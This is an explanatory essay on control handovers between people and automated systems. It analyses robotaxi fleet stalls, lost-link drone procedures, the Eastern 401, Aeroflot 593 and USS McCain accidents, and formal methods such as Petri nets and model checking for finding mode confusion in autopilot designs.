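### When a whole fleet waits

The calculation assumes one machine and one operator, but robotaxi companies share a few remote staff among many cars. A single fault can therefore leave much of the fleet waiting.

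Over about 90 minutes on the night of 28 June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco stopped after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages that WIRED obtained. Stopping may have been a reasonable minimal risk manoeuvre for each car, but it left the city with dozens of obstacles at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a blackout in San Francisco that affected about 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights over a large area. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant for confirmation. The company later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars stood in the road while they waited. Waymo suspended its service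 that evening and resumed it the next day.

The assistants were reachable in principle, but they received too many questions to answer promptly. While a car waits for a reply, an overloaded assistant is hard to distinguish from an absent one.

This can happen suddenly. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 assistants, and each question takes half a minute to answer. If every car asks one question per hour of driving, eight or nine assistants can handle the work. If a blackout then makes each car ask one every five minutes of driving, the 20 assistants can answer 40 questions a minute, which keeps only about 200 cars moving. Another 20 cars are getting an answer, and the remaining 780 are waiting, each for nearly 20 minutes.

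The company would need about 90 assistants to answer these questions without a queue, and most of them would have no work on ordinary days. Reducing the number of questions is cheaper. Waymo announced that it would send its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and that it would improve its emergency planning and its training for first responders. The first measure gives the cars more authority in the very conditions where the designers had thought a human check worthwhile. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage, but the figure doesn't show how many crossings involved human help or how many near misses there were.

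A deadline would also have limited the congestion, because a car that had waited 30 seconds for an answer could have looked for a place to pull over instead of blocking the lane. But a car that pulls over by itself can make things worse, as the Cruise collision of 2023 showed, so it should first confirm that the way is clear.

### Stopping, continuing or returning

Stopping is safest when the machine can stay still without endangering anyone. A slow robot in a field can usually do this, but a car at a junction may block an ambulance, and a drone can hover only until its battery runs down. Stopping is also less attractive when more machines might stop at once.

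Continuing makes sense if other people expect the machine to continue and the rest of the task does not require the operator. Aviation has such a rule for crewed aircraft. In the United States, pilots whose radio fails in cloud normally follow the route that controllers last assigned, and the controllers keep other traffic out of their way. The pilots' predictability protects everyone, even if a different route would have been shorter. The rule works less well for a drone inspecting a disaster site, because the operator's main job there is to respond to unexpected events.

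Returning takes the machine towards places where the link recently worked, which helps if distance or terrain caused the loss. It does not help if the radio on board has failed, and it may make matters worse if someone is jamming signals near the base. The machine must also have enough energy. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second through the air and uses 40% of its battery flying out with a tailwind of 5 metres per second. It covers the ground at 25 metres per second on the way out but only 15 on the way back, so the return takes two-thirds longer and needs about 67% of the battery, when only 60% is left. If the drone followed a fixed rule to return, it would come down short of the base, but if it compared its options, it could land somewhere suitable on the way.

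All three choices can respect the human's authority, as Billings meant it, if she approved them before the flight and can change them once the link returns. She can't correct them while the link is down. That is a reason to let the machine depart from her plan when it can detect that the plan has become impossible, as the Predator's climb was, but not merely because it calculates a slightly better result.

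Operators could settle much of the disagreement over timeouts by publishing the cause and length of each lost link, what the machine did and what state it was in when contact returned. If 95 of 100 interruptions end within ten seconds and the other five last more than ten minutes, a drone that waits ten seconds before turning back abandons five flights, while one that turns back immediately abandons all 100. In the five serious cases, the wait delays the return by only ten seconds. If most interruptions last a minute or more, the same wait achieves little. Companies could also vary the timeout at random within a range they already consider safe, and compare the results.

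Fleets would need their own records as well as those of single machines, because the worst cases occur when many links or many assistants fail at once. Companies would have to practise for these failures, first in simulation and then by disconnecting a growing share of their cars on quiet streets. A count of collisions involving a company's own cars would miss gridlock, so regulators would also need to know how long the queue for assistance became, how many minutes the cars blocked a lane and whether they delayed emergency vehicles.

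## How a task ends up with nobody in control, and how this is noticed

A drone that loses its link can still follow a procedure loaded before the flight. But a task can also go uncontrolled when every link works and the people are at their posts. The agents then do not dispute who controls the task, because each either believes that another is doing it or does not know that they have become responsible for it.

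### Four routes to an uncontrolled task

- The machine stops controlling something, and the people who should take over miss the notice or never receive one.
- One agent releases control before another has accepted it.
- Each agent waits for the other to act.
- Control moves to a station that nobody is watching.

Releasing control too early is dangerous even if the gap lasts only seconds. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second stops steering as it signals the driver to take over, and the driver responds 3 seconds later. The car covers 90 metres with nobody steering. If its wheels straighten on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up about 8 metres off course, which is more than two lane widths. After one second it would have been only 0.9 metres off, because the error grows with the square of the distance.

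An agent can be left waiting for a resource in the state that Tessier and Dehais call cooperation, in which neither agent may take a resource from the other. For example, a survey boat might have an autopilot that steers whenever nobody is using the joystick. The operator leaves a bag leaning on the joystick and goes below. The autopilot waits for her to release the steering, while she assumes that the autopilot is steering, so neither is steering. If the autopilot had the right to pre-empt, it could take over the steering when the boat came too close to a rock.

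### Eastern Air Lines flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami with 176 people on board. The green light that should have confirmed its nose wheel was down and locked did not come on. The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the dark Everglades. The captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot, and the crew began working on the light. The first officer removed its cover and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain helped him, while the flight engineer climbed into a bay under the cockpit to check the wheel by eye.

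According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973), the autopilot was probably holding the altitude at first. A push or pull of 15 to 20 pounds (about 7 to 9 kg) on the control column cancelled that function without disengaging the autopilot, although the FAA calls this a disconnection. The engagement lever stayed where it was and no disconnect warning appeared. The only signs were that a light below the windscreen went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' panels. The autopilot then held the angle of the nose instead of the altitude, so a light touch on the column or a reduction in thrust could start a descent.

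The flight recorder registered a slight downward jolt 288 seconds before the crash, as the captain was ordering the flight engineer below. The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed the control column as he turned to speak, but could not establish this. The aircraft lost 100 feet before a nose-up input stopped the descent. Later, one or both pilots reduced the thrust, and the aircraft began to sink again. The autopilot was still steering towards the selected heading, but neither it nor the crew was controlling the altitude.

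A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too low. A light should have flashed too, but according to the FAA, Eastern's aircraft suppressed it below 2,500 feet. About a minute later, the approach controller's radar display showed the aircraft at 900 feet. He knew that the new equipment sometimes showed false altitudes for two or three sweeps, so he asked only how things were coming along. The crew asked to turn back. During the turn, the first officer noticed that something had happened to the altitude, and the aircraft struck the ground seconds later. The crash killed 101 people, including two who died later of their injuries. The nose wheel had been down, but both bulbs in its light had burned out.

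The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. This is fair, since the altimeters showed the descent. The captain had not given anyone the sole job of flying, and the first officer was trying to fly and repair the light at the same time. But the aircraft's designers had made the loss of altitude hold much less conspicuous than a full disconnection of the autopilot, although it could be just as dangerous.

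### What pilots look at

Pilots may miss such a change even when nothing else distracts them. Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens (2001) recorded the eye movements of airline pilots flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at basic instruments, such as those for speed and altitude, much more than at the labels showing which automation mode was active. They often failed to check a mode they had just selected, and they missed changes that the automation made by itself.

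A label that quietly disappears is therefore a poor way to tell pilots that the machine has stopped doing something. An alarm for the effect, such as a departure from the chosen altitude, concerns something they already watch, but it comes later. At 200 feet per minute, the rate at which flight 401 first began to sink, an aircraft takes 75 seconds to lose 250 feet.

### Aeroflot flight 593

On 22 March 1994, a pilot of an Airbus A310 left his seat without handing over control, and a few minutes later the autopilot partly disengaged. The aircraft was flying from Moscow to Hong Kong at night, at 10,100 metres. The captain was resting in the cabin, and a relief captain, Kudrinsky, had the left seat. According to the Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994), Kudrinsky let his 13-year-old daughter and then his 15-year-old son sit there. He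 did not formally transfer control to the co-pilot, so he was still responsible for flying an aircraft whose controls he could not reach properly.

Kudrinsky moved the autopilot's heading knob to show each child how the aircraft turned. He also let his son turn the control wheel. As the autopilot rolled the aircraft from one side to the other, the son, the co-pilot or both held the wheels a few degrees to the right. When the total force reached 11 to 13 kg, a safety mechanism disconnected the autopilot's motor from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control bank. The mechanism is designed to let a pilot overpower a faulty autopilot.

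The autopilot remained engaged and still held the altitude, but it no longer controlled the bank. No light or sound indicated this, and the display still showed the previous mode. Even a pilot who remembered the override would have expected it to need more force, because the manual gave a figure of 15 to 17 kg. The Russian Ministry of Transport concluded that the co-pilot would have felt the release if he had been holding the controls alone. Because the boy was also holding them, the co-pilot could have thought the boy had caused the change.

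The aircraft then rolled to the right at 2.5 degrees per second, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. At that rate, it takes 12 seconds to go from a normal 15-degree bank to 45 degrees, where the autopilot could no longer maintain altitude. The aircraft began to shake, which alerted Kudrinsky. He told the co-pilot to take control while he struggled to get back into his own seat. The co-pilot's seat was as far back as it would go, so he took another two or three seconds to reach the wheel. The bank increased to 90 degrees, and the aircraft stalled, spun and crashed, killing all 75 people on board.

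The Russian Ministry of Transport condemned the crew's indiscipline, but it also quoted airworthiness standards that call for a noticeable signal when an autopilot disengages or changes mode. There was no such signal, so the people at the wheels did not know that the override had given them control of the bank. The boy's hands influenced the aircraft, but he did not have control as Flemisch and colleagues define it, because he could not make the aircraft do what he wanted.

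### The USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S McCain was entering the busy Singapore Strait. Its crew could steer from five stations. The official Singaporean report, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), records that the captain had ordered a change from automatic steering to a backup manual mode. In this mode, any station could take the steering or the throttles without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had them. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* explains that this removed a safeguard, since a transfer otherwise needed action by two people. An extract from the Navy's report, which the consultant Paradies (2017) reproduces, describes control as offered at all the other stations.

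The captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the speed at once. He ordered control of the throttles moved to a second station on the bridge, the lee helm, and the crew began the transfer at about 5:20. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), someone unintentionally moved control of the steering there too. The helmsman could no longer steer, and at about 5:21 he reported a loss of steering. The steering worked throughout, but it was now controlled from the lee helm, where nobody was using it.

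The destroyer was turning left towards a tanker, the Alnic MC, less than 0.3 nautical miles (about 550 metres) away. The captain ordered a lower speed. According to the NTSB findings that PassageMaker reprints, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, which made the ship turn left faster, and the bridge team did not notice. The crew in aft steering, the emergency station at the stern, took control of the steering. The helmsman took it back, and then the crew in aft steering took it again. While testing the steering, they turned the rudder 33 degrees to the left. The crew applied right rudder too late to avoid a collision. The tanker struck the destroyer just before 5:24, killing ten sailors.

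The NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also named the backup mode as a contributing factor and wanted crews to use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency.

The crew's mistaken diagnosis made matters worse. A crew that believes the steering has failed tries another station, and each transfer makes it harder to know who is steering. If someone had first checked which station had control, the crew could have moved control back. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a ship that lost steering. Its chief engineer contacted the bridge, discovered the error and shifted control back. In another case, a faulty compass display showed a turn, and the helmsman corrected for it. When the ship swung, he and a safety officer suspected a loss of steering, although the trouble began with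 the display.

### Making sure that someone has accepted

Pilots commonly transfer control in three spoken steps: one pilot offers it, the other accepts, and the first confirms. This exchange takes little effort and would have exposed the missing handover on the Aeroflot flight. It could not have revealed the autopilot's partial release, because it only covers transfers between the pilots. A spoken transfer can also differ from what happens to the controls. On the McCain, the captain ordered control of the throttles to be transferred, but control of the steering moved as well.

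A safer rule is that the agent in control keeps control until the other has accepted it. In the car example, the automation would keep steering for the 90 metres the car travels before the driver responds. How well the rule works depends on what counts as acceptance. If the automation stops steering when the driver touches the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but she starts to steer only after 3 seconds, the car still travels 45 metres with nobody steering. Counting only a deliberate steering movement as acceptance would close this gap.

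Crew members can also accept control by accident. In the McCain's backup mode, other stations could take the steering at any time, so a single mistaken action at one of them was enough to transfer it. Requiring two people to act prevents this, but it can be fatal if the person who must release control is unconscious or the station is on fire. A ship could still let one person take over in an emergency, but sound an alarm at both stations whenever this happens, so that a helmsman who lost the steering would know at once where it had gone.

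A rule that the agent in control must keep control until another agent accepts it fails when the first agent cannot continue. The autopilot on Air France flight 447 could not have waited for the pilots to accept, because it no longer had reliable airspeed data. Designers need a simpler fallback for such failures, and an alarm that shows exactly what the machine has stopped doing.

### Checking that someone is still there

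Trains have long carried devices that check on the driver. The simplest is a pedal or handle that the driver must keep in position, and releasing it applies the brakes. A vigilance device also requires the driver to respond at intervals, such as by pressing a button or moving a control.

Suppose a device prompts a train driver to press a button every 60 seconds, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond within 5 seconds. If the driver collapses at a random moment between prompts, the brakes come on after 35 seconds on average and 65 at most. At 30 metres per second, the train travels an average of 1,050 metres before braking starts. Prompting every 20 seconds reduces the average to 450 metres, but it interrupts the driver three times as often and makes it more likely that the driver will press the button out of habit, without paying attention.

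A pedal has a different weakness, because an incapacitated driver's legs can hold it in position. In January 2003, a train driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney. The official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal in position. The train derailed on a curve, killing him and six passengers. A device that required the driver to act repeatedly would probably have stopped the train.

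Neither kind of device would have helped on Eastern 401, because the pilots were awake, talking and using their hands, and would have answered any prompt. Vigilance devices detect whether a person can respond, but not whether that person is controlling the task.

Heartbeat signals have the same limitation for machines. The Aeroflot autopilot was running normally and still holding the altitude, so its heartbeat would have been normal. Activity of the wrong kind can also keep resetting a timeout. On the McCain, people at several stations were busy with the controls while the ship turned towards the tanker.

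A better check compares what an agent commands with what happens. If an autopilot commands less bank and the bank increases, something has separated the autopilot from the controls or is overpowering it. This check could have revealed the Aeroflot problem within seconds if it allowed for gusts and normal delays. It would not have detected the loss of altitude hold on Eastern 401, because the autopilot no longer had an altitude to maintain.

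The most direct remedy is a display showing who controls each part of the task. It has to show which controller is actually connected, whereas the Aeroflot display showed the mode that someone had selected. It should also show plainly when there is no controller, instead of just removing the label. But the findings of Mumaw and colleagues suggest that pilots would often not look at the display, so a sound or a change in the instrument they are already watching would have to alert them to the loss of control.

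### The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland

A machine can also register a person as absent when they are there. Garmin Autoland can choose an airport, fly to it, land and shut down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts automatically if the pilot does nothing for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports the operator's account that the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. When the pressure fell below a safe level, Garmin's Autoland system started an emergency descent and flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. According to Garmin, as cited in ABC News'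 *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), this was the system's first use in an emergency.

The system announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and gave the runway and time to landing. Another pilot heard one of the King Air's crew, apparently speaking through a mask, report the loss of pressure, and then heard nothing more from him. The tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio, kept other traffic away and cleared it to land on any runway. It landed safely. Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology* initially reported that the pilot had been incapacitated.

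The operator denied this, saying that the pilots had chosen to leave the system on while they monitored it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The pilots were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function" as a reason for leaving it on.

If this account is right, the aircraft was always under control, because Autoland was flying it and the pilots could have taken over. But people on the ground wrongly believed that the pilots were unable to fly. The system had inferred this from the cabin pressure. That was a reasonable precaution, since lack of oxygen can impair pilots before they realise it. Once the pilots showed that they were alert, the system could usefully have broadcast that they were conscious and that Autoland was flying. It might also have helped if the pilots could have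 taken over the radio completely while leaving the landing to Autoland.

### Would the Toulouse controller notice?

Mercier and colleagues built two conflict types into their authority controller, and neither covers a resource without a user. A pre-emption conflict requires two users. A destruction conflict requires a resource to disappear, but an aircraft's controls still exist after the autopilot disconnects. In the controller's graph, they would look like any other idle resource.

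The controller could still detect the consequences if its designers had listed the right resources. The following table shows how the two definitions apply to the three accidents.

| Accident | What the graph would show | When the controller could find a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern 401 | No task using the controls to hold the altitude | When the aircraft left its permitted altitude |
| Aeroflot 593 | The autopilot as a user of the ailerons | When the bank exceeded its limit |
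| USS John S. McCain | The lee helm as the only user of the steering | When the ship came too close to the tanker |

Each of these would be a destruction conflict, because a safe altitude, bank or distance would no longer exist, but it would be detected only after the danger had developed. The Aeroflot and McCain cases are harder to detect, because the graph would show a user and no sign of trouble.

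A third conflict type could close part of the gap, in which a current goal needs a resource but no agent is using it for that goal. The controller would ignore idle resources that nothing needs, such as a camera between inspections, to avoid constant alarms. On Eastern 401, it could have raised a conflict as soon as altitude hold ended, if it still had 2,000 feet as a goal. It would also need to check that the agent listed as using a resource was having the intended effect. On the McCain, for example, it could have compared the ordered course with the ship's turn and detected that the lee helm was sending no steering commands.

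### Who should hold control by default

Billings's principle is that the human has control by default. The crews of Eastern 401 and Aeroflot 593 had the right to take over throughout but did not do so in time, so the principle works only if a particular person is responsible for the task and the notice of a change in control is too conspicuous to miss. A captain can meet the first condition by assigning one pilot only to fly.

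Inagaki's approach would let the machine take over a task that people have stopped doing. An autopilot could have stopped Eastern 401's descent well above the ground. But it would have needed to distinguish an accidental push on the column from a deliberate one, because pilots also normally descended in that mode by pushing the column lightly. A question or an alarm would have been suitable while the aircraft was high, and an automatic climb only when little time remained.

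The Toulouse approach can assign a default holder to each resource. This suits cases like Eastern 401 and Aeroflot 593, where the machine stopped controlling one part of the flying but still controlled another. But people must remember who holds each resource, so the designers would have to keep the number of separate defaults small.

Designers who want to avoid short-notice takeovers would leave control with the machine until a person accepts it or the machine reaches a low-risk state. This keeps the machine from giving up control too early, but it helps less on a ship that people are steering by hand. A destroyer in a crowded strait also cannot stop instantly, and it may become harder to steer as it slows.

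By default, the agent in control should generally keep it until another agent has accepted it and is visibly having an effect. If the agent in control fails, a fallback that designers chose in advance should take over the most urgent part of the task. Two agents may then both act for a few seconds. This overlap is usually safer than a gap with nobody in control, but the two may work against each other, as they did at Nagoya. The agent giving up control should therefore stop as soon as the other's commands take effect, and an alarm should sound if the two start to oppose each other.

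## Can conflicts be found in a design before the system is used?

Investigators discovered the unannounced mode changes on Eastern 401 and Aeroflot 593 only after the aircraft had crashed. Designers could look for such changes much earlier, because an autopilot has a limited number of modes and fixed rules for moving between them. A program can work through every sequence of events that these rules allow. The pilot is harder to include because nobody can write down all the rules a pilot follows, so researchers have modelled something simpler, such as what the pilot knows about the machine's state or expects the machine to do.

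### How a Petri net reveals a conflict

A Petri net is a diagram of what a system can do next. Circles called places stand for possible states, and a token in a place shows that the system is in that state. Bars called transitions stand for events. Arrows connect places to transitions and transitions to places. When an event occurs, its transition fires only if every place with an arrow to that transition holds a token. Firing removes these tokens and puts tokens in the places that the transition's arrows lead to. A transition is dead if no later sequence of events can make it fire.

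Pizziol and colleagues' general model of a shared machine uses one token for the machine's actual state and another for the operator's knowledge of it. Suppose the machine is a heater with an on button and an off button. When the operator presses a button, both tokens move, because she knows what she has done. She can keep switching the heater on and off indefinitely, so neither transition is dead.

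A timer that can switch the heater on without alerting her adds a hidden transition, which moves the machine's token but not hers.

| Event | Heater | Operator's belief | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Off | She switches it on, or the timer does |
| She switches it on | On | On | She switches it off |
| She switches it off | Off | Off | She switches it on, or the timer does |
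| The timer switches it on | On | Off | Nothing |

In the last row, both of her transitions are dead. The on button has no effect because the heater is already on, and she has no reason to press the off button because she believes the heater is off.

A program could instead look for mismatches between the two tokens, but the designers would have to tell it which places should match. Pizziol and colleagues think it is hardly possible to list every such mismatch. A dead transition is easier to find, because the program only has to follow the arrows.

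However, this check can miss a temporary mismatch. If the timer also switches the heater off, the tokens match again and no transition is dead, although the operator could have burnt herself in the meantime. A transition can also be dead for a harmless reason. An airbag, for example, can inflate only once, and this confuses nobody. The researchers therefore also compare the net with patterns known to cause trouble.

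### The MD-88 that climbed through its target altitude

Pizziol and colleagues developed the method from two real cases. One occurred in a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) gives the sequence of events.

The MD-88's autopilot had a pitch mode, which controlled how the aircraft climbed, and a separate altitude capture function. If altitude capture was armed, the aircraft stopped climbing at the altitude the pilot had selected. Otherwise it could keep climbing past that altitude.

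1. The captain selected 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, and told the autopilot to climb at about 2,000 feet per minute.
2. At 4,000 feet, he switched to a pitch mode that held the airspeed. Altitude capture remained armed.
3. Three seconds later, the autopilot switched itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly and disarmed altitude capture.
4. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned a wheel to select a climb of about 4,000 feet per minute. This cancelled the levelling-off mode.
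5. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, he said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude-hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

In the Petri net, when the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, the autopilot holds it only if altitude capture is armed or the levelling-off mode is active. The autopilot had ended one of these conditions and the captain the other, so the transition to altitude hold could no longer fire and the aircraft kept climbing. This net represents what the captain did, not what he knew, so the blockage appears on the autopilot's side.

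The letters "ALT" disappearing from a small display window were the only sign that altitude capture was no longer armed. Nobody can read a display and respond in a tenth of a second, so the captain had probably begun to turn the wheel before the mode changed. A better notice could have helped him only after the change, in the 15 seconds or so before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

### The drone that resumed with the wrong phase

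The other case happened by chance in July 2011, while ONERA was testing the planning software of Ressac, an uncrewed helicopter. The plan had three phases, in which Ressac was to fly to waypoint alpha, then beta, then gamma. A safety pilot could take over with an exclusion switch, but the software had no information about the switch's position.

| Event | Phase in the software | Phase the team expected |
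|---|---|---|
| Ressac flies towards alpha | 1 | 1 |
| It begins to rain, and the safety pilot takes over | 1 | 1 |
| The safety pilot accidentally flies over alpha while trying to land | 2 | 1 |
| The rain stops, and the safety pilot returns control to the autopilot | 2 | 1 |

Ressac then headed for beta, although the team expected it to continue to alpha. The software had already sent the message that alpha was reached, but in the net this message can update the human side only while the autopilot is flying. The message would not be sent again, so the transition that should have moved the team's token to phase 2 could never fire.

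The team thought the machine had failed and began to panic. Besides the pilots, about a dozen people were checking the flight or doing other work, but nobody interpreted Ressac's behaviour correctly, and additional observers are little help if they all rely on the same outdated plan.

### Three patterns and two repairs

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, describe three patterns in which a hidden transition leaves the operator with a false belief:

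- **Automatic change:** the machine changes its state without the operator's knowledge.
- **Nullified command:** the operator changes the machine's state, and the machine changes it back without her knowledge.
- **Side effect:** the operator changes one setting, and the machine also changes another.

*Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots* (Dehais, Goudou and colleagues, 2005) describes three incidents that roughly fit these patterns. In one, the autopilot disconnected because the aircraft was flying too fast. The overspeed alarm took priority over the disconnection alarm, so the crew dealt with the speed but did not notice that the autopilot was off.

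In another incident, an aircraft descending to land flew too fast for its configuration, and the autopilot abandoned the descent and began climbing to the altitude that the crew had set for a go-around. This nullified the crew's command to descend, although they could presumably see the climb. In the remaining incident, a pilot selected a new waypoint about 1,200 feet above the ground, which changed the route and, as a side effect, the vertical mode. The crew did not notice at once, and the aircraft levelled off at around 400 feet.

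Designers can repair a hidden transition by requiring the operator to confirm it, or by letting the machine change state by itself and inform the operator. Ressac's software could have waited for the team to confirm the phase before resuming the flight, or displayed its next waypoint when the safety pilot returned control.

Sharing the decision with the operator is the more reliable fix, but it takes time, and a protection against excessive speed may be useless if it has to wait for the pilot's consent. Informing the operator is quicker but less reliable, since she may miss or misunderstand the notice, as most participants did in the Toulouse battery experiment. Pizziol and colleagues therefore propose that a notice should leave the position of her token uncertain, because she may know the new state, still believe in the old one or have drawn some other conclusion.

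Designers cannot remove every hidden transition. According to the 2014 paper, every existing autopilot disconnects if the aircraft flies too fast, because no control law can fly it outside its flight envelope. In such cases, designers have to rely on better notices and training.

### Ten pilots in a simulator

Pizziol and colleagues tested the method on an autopilot they designed for a flight simulator, modelling its logic as a Petri net. The analysis found three automatic changes that would certainly block the net if the pilot missed them. Ten light-aircraft pilots then flew a 15-minute scenario containing all three.

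The experimenters prepared the pilots by telling them to expect abnormal situations and having them recall the autopilot's logic at least twice. The pilots also practised recovering from all three conflicts during an hour of simulator training.

The first conflict, a speed-protection climb, came shortly after take-off. The controller ordered the pilots to level off immediately because another aircraft was 600 feet above. The pilots' aircraft was close to its maximum speed, so the autopilot raised the nose to slow it down and climbed at 1,000 feet per minute towards the other aircraft. One pilot avoided the conflict by slowing the aircraft, and only one of the other nine solved it.

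Later, as the aircraft approached 11,000 feet, a jet stream briefly pushed it over its speed limit. The autopilot disconnected, but the overspeed alarm silenced the disconnection alarm, and the aircraft kept climbing. All ten pilots noticed, and seven solved the problem. Pressing the autopilot button would have solved it.

The last conflict arose when two rules contradicted each other. The controller told the pilots to accelerate during a descent. When the aircraft neared its maximum speed, the speed protection required a climb, but the selected altitude was below the aircraft, so the autopilot levelled off. One pilot never flew fast enough to trigger this, and only one of the remaining nine solved it.

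| | Speed-protection climb | Autopilot disconnection | Interrupted descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots who faced it | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Pilots who noticed at the time | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| First relevant action | 9 seconds (one pilot) | 3 to 37 seconds | 25 to 40 seconds (three pilots) |
| Pilots who solved it | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The paper is not entirely consistent about what participants noticed. All eight pilots who failed to stop the speed-protection climb said afterwards that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the excess altitude, but the results table lists one of them as having noticed. According to the abstract, every participant detected the interrupted descent, but the table shows that eight of nine did.

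Of the eight pilots who faced all three conflicts, one solved the climb, five solved the disconnection and one solved the interrupted descent. The difference was statistically significant, but the pilots had less time to respond to the climb. They failed it if they went more than 100 feet too high, which takes 6 seconds at 1,000 feet per minute. The pilot who solved it acted after 9 seconds, which was still soon enough, presumably because the aircraft took a few seconds to reach that rate. In the other two conflicts, the limit was 500 feet from the intended altitude or path, and the aircraft took about half a minute to exceed it at the selected rates.

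The disconnection and the interrupted descent therefore allow a fairer comparison. The pilots had about the same time in both and nearly all of them noticed both, but many more solved the disconnection, probably because they understood it. They had been watching the altimeter as they approached 11,000 feet and saw it pass that altitude. After the interrupted descent, only one pilot said he had understood what the autopilot was doing, and the others thought it had failed.

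A quick response was not always enough. Two of the three pilots who failed to resolve the disconnection took their first relevant action within 9 seconds, faster than most of those who succeeded.

The results show that the method can find changes that confuse trained pilots, but not how well it separates dangerous changes from harmless ones. All three conflicts look equally bad in the net, which gives no measure of severity. The scenario also included no automatic changes that the analysis had judged safe, and the pilots might have handled those just as badly. All three conflicts belonged to the automatic-change pattern, so the other two patterns were not tested.

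The conflicts always came in the same order, which may have affected the results. The climb came first, when the pilots were busy programming the autopilot, and the interrupted descent came after two other surprises. Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that airline pilots have more experience with automation. A better experiment would use airline pilots, vary the order and the workload, and mix the predicted conflicts with changes that are harmless according to the net.

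### Checking the machine against what the pilot expects

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, had already analysed the MD-88 case differently. He described the pilot's mental model (their idea of how the autopilot works) as a second, simpler machine. A program then used a technique called model checking to run both machines through every possible sequence of events and report any sequence after which they disagreed.

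In Rushby's mental model, altitude capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot disarms it. The real autopilot disarms it earlier, but this doesn't surprise the pilot as long as the aircraft still levels off. The program therefore checked whether the pilot would expect the climb to stop whenever altitude capture was armed or the levelling-off mode was active, and at no other time.

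An automated check of the design found a violation in 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. In the sequence it found, the pilot arms altitude capture, the aircraft approaches the selected altitude, and the pilot selects a new climb rate. The same sequence occurred in the simulator.

Rushby then tested a repair that two other researchers had suggested, which kept altitude capture armed until the autopilot began to hold an altitude. The program found that if the pilot set the autopilot to hold its present altitude during the climb, altitude capture would disarm, although the pilot would expect it to stay armed. After Rushby corrected this, the program found that pressing the capture button again during the level-off would appear to cancel the manoeuvre, but the aircraft would still level off. He made the autopilot ignore the button at that stage, and the program found no disagreement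 in any of the seven states that remained possible.

A repair can create a new conflict that a person reading the design overlooks. Each check took a fraction of a second, so Rushby could test every change immediately. A simulator study with real crews would have taken far longer and could have covered only a small part of the possible sequences.

He also added a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether altitude capture is armed. This produced many disagreements, but if a light showed the true state and the pilot checked it before every action, none of them affected the pilot's own actions. Judging by the eye movements that Mumaw and colleagues recorded, pilots are unlikely to check that regularly.

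Pizziol and colleagues object that Rushby has to make assumptions about what pilots believe, but their own method assumes that pilots know the autopilot's logic and what each notice means. It can therefore find a change that a pilot misses, but not a pilot's mistaken belief about the rules. The interrupted descent suggests that this limitation matters, since most pilots noticed the change but misunderstood it, shortly after explaining the logic correctly in training.

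Rushby's method can represent such a misunderstanding, but only if someone thinks of the mistaken belief. He suggests taking mental models from training materials and simplifying them as people tend to. He does not claim to prove that a design is free of surprises, and he did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot. His method also leaves out overload and the difficulty of recalling the right model under pressure. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined model checking with simulation to look for automation surprises early in design.

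### Recent work on people and machines together

Work on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, provides some evidence that formal checks find faults in real products. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers built a model from the pumps' software and checked whether it met requirements based on human factors. The researchers found real problems in the interaction design of several manufacturers' pumps, even when they had only part of the software.

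According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), many robotics methods treat a person as a source of uncertainty in the robot's surroundings. Others model the person as an opponent or a partner, and some do not model the person at all. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), on robots that help people dress, notes that an earlier set of requirement patterns for mobile robots did not explicitly include the human team member.

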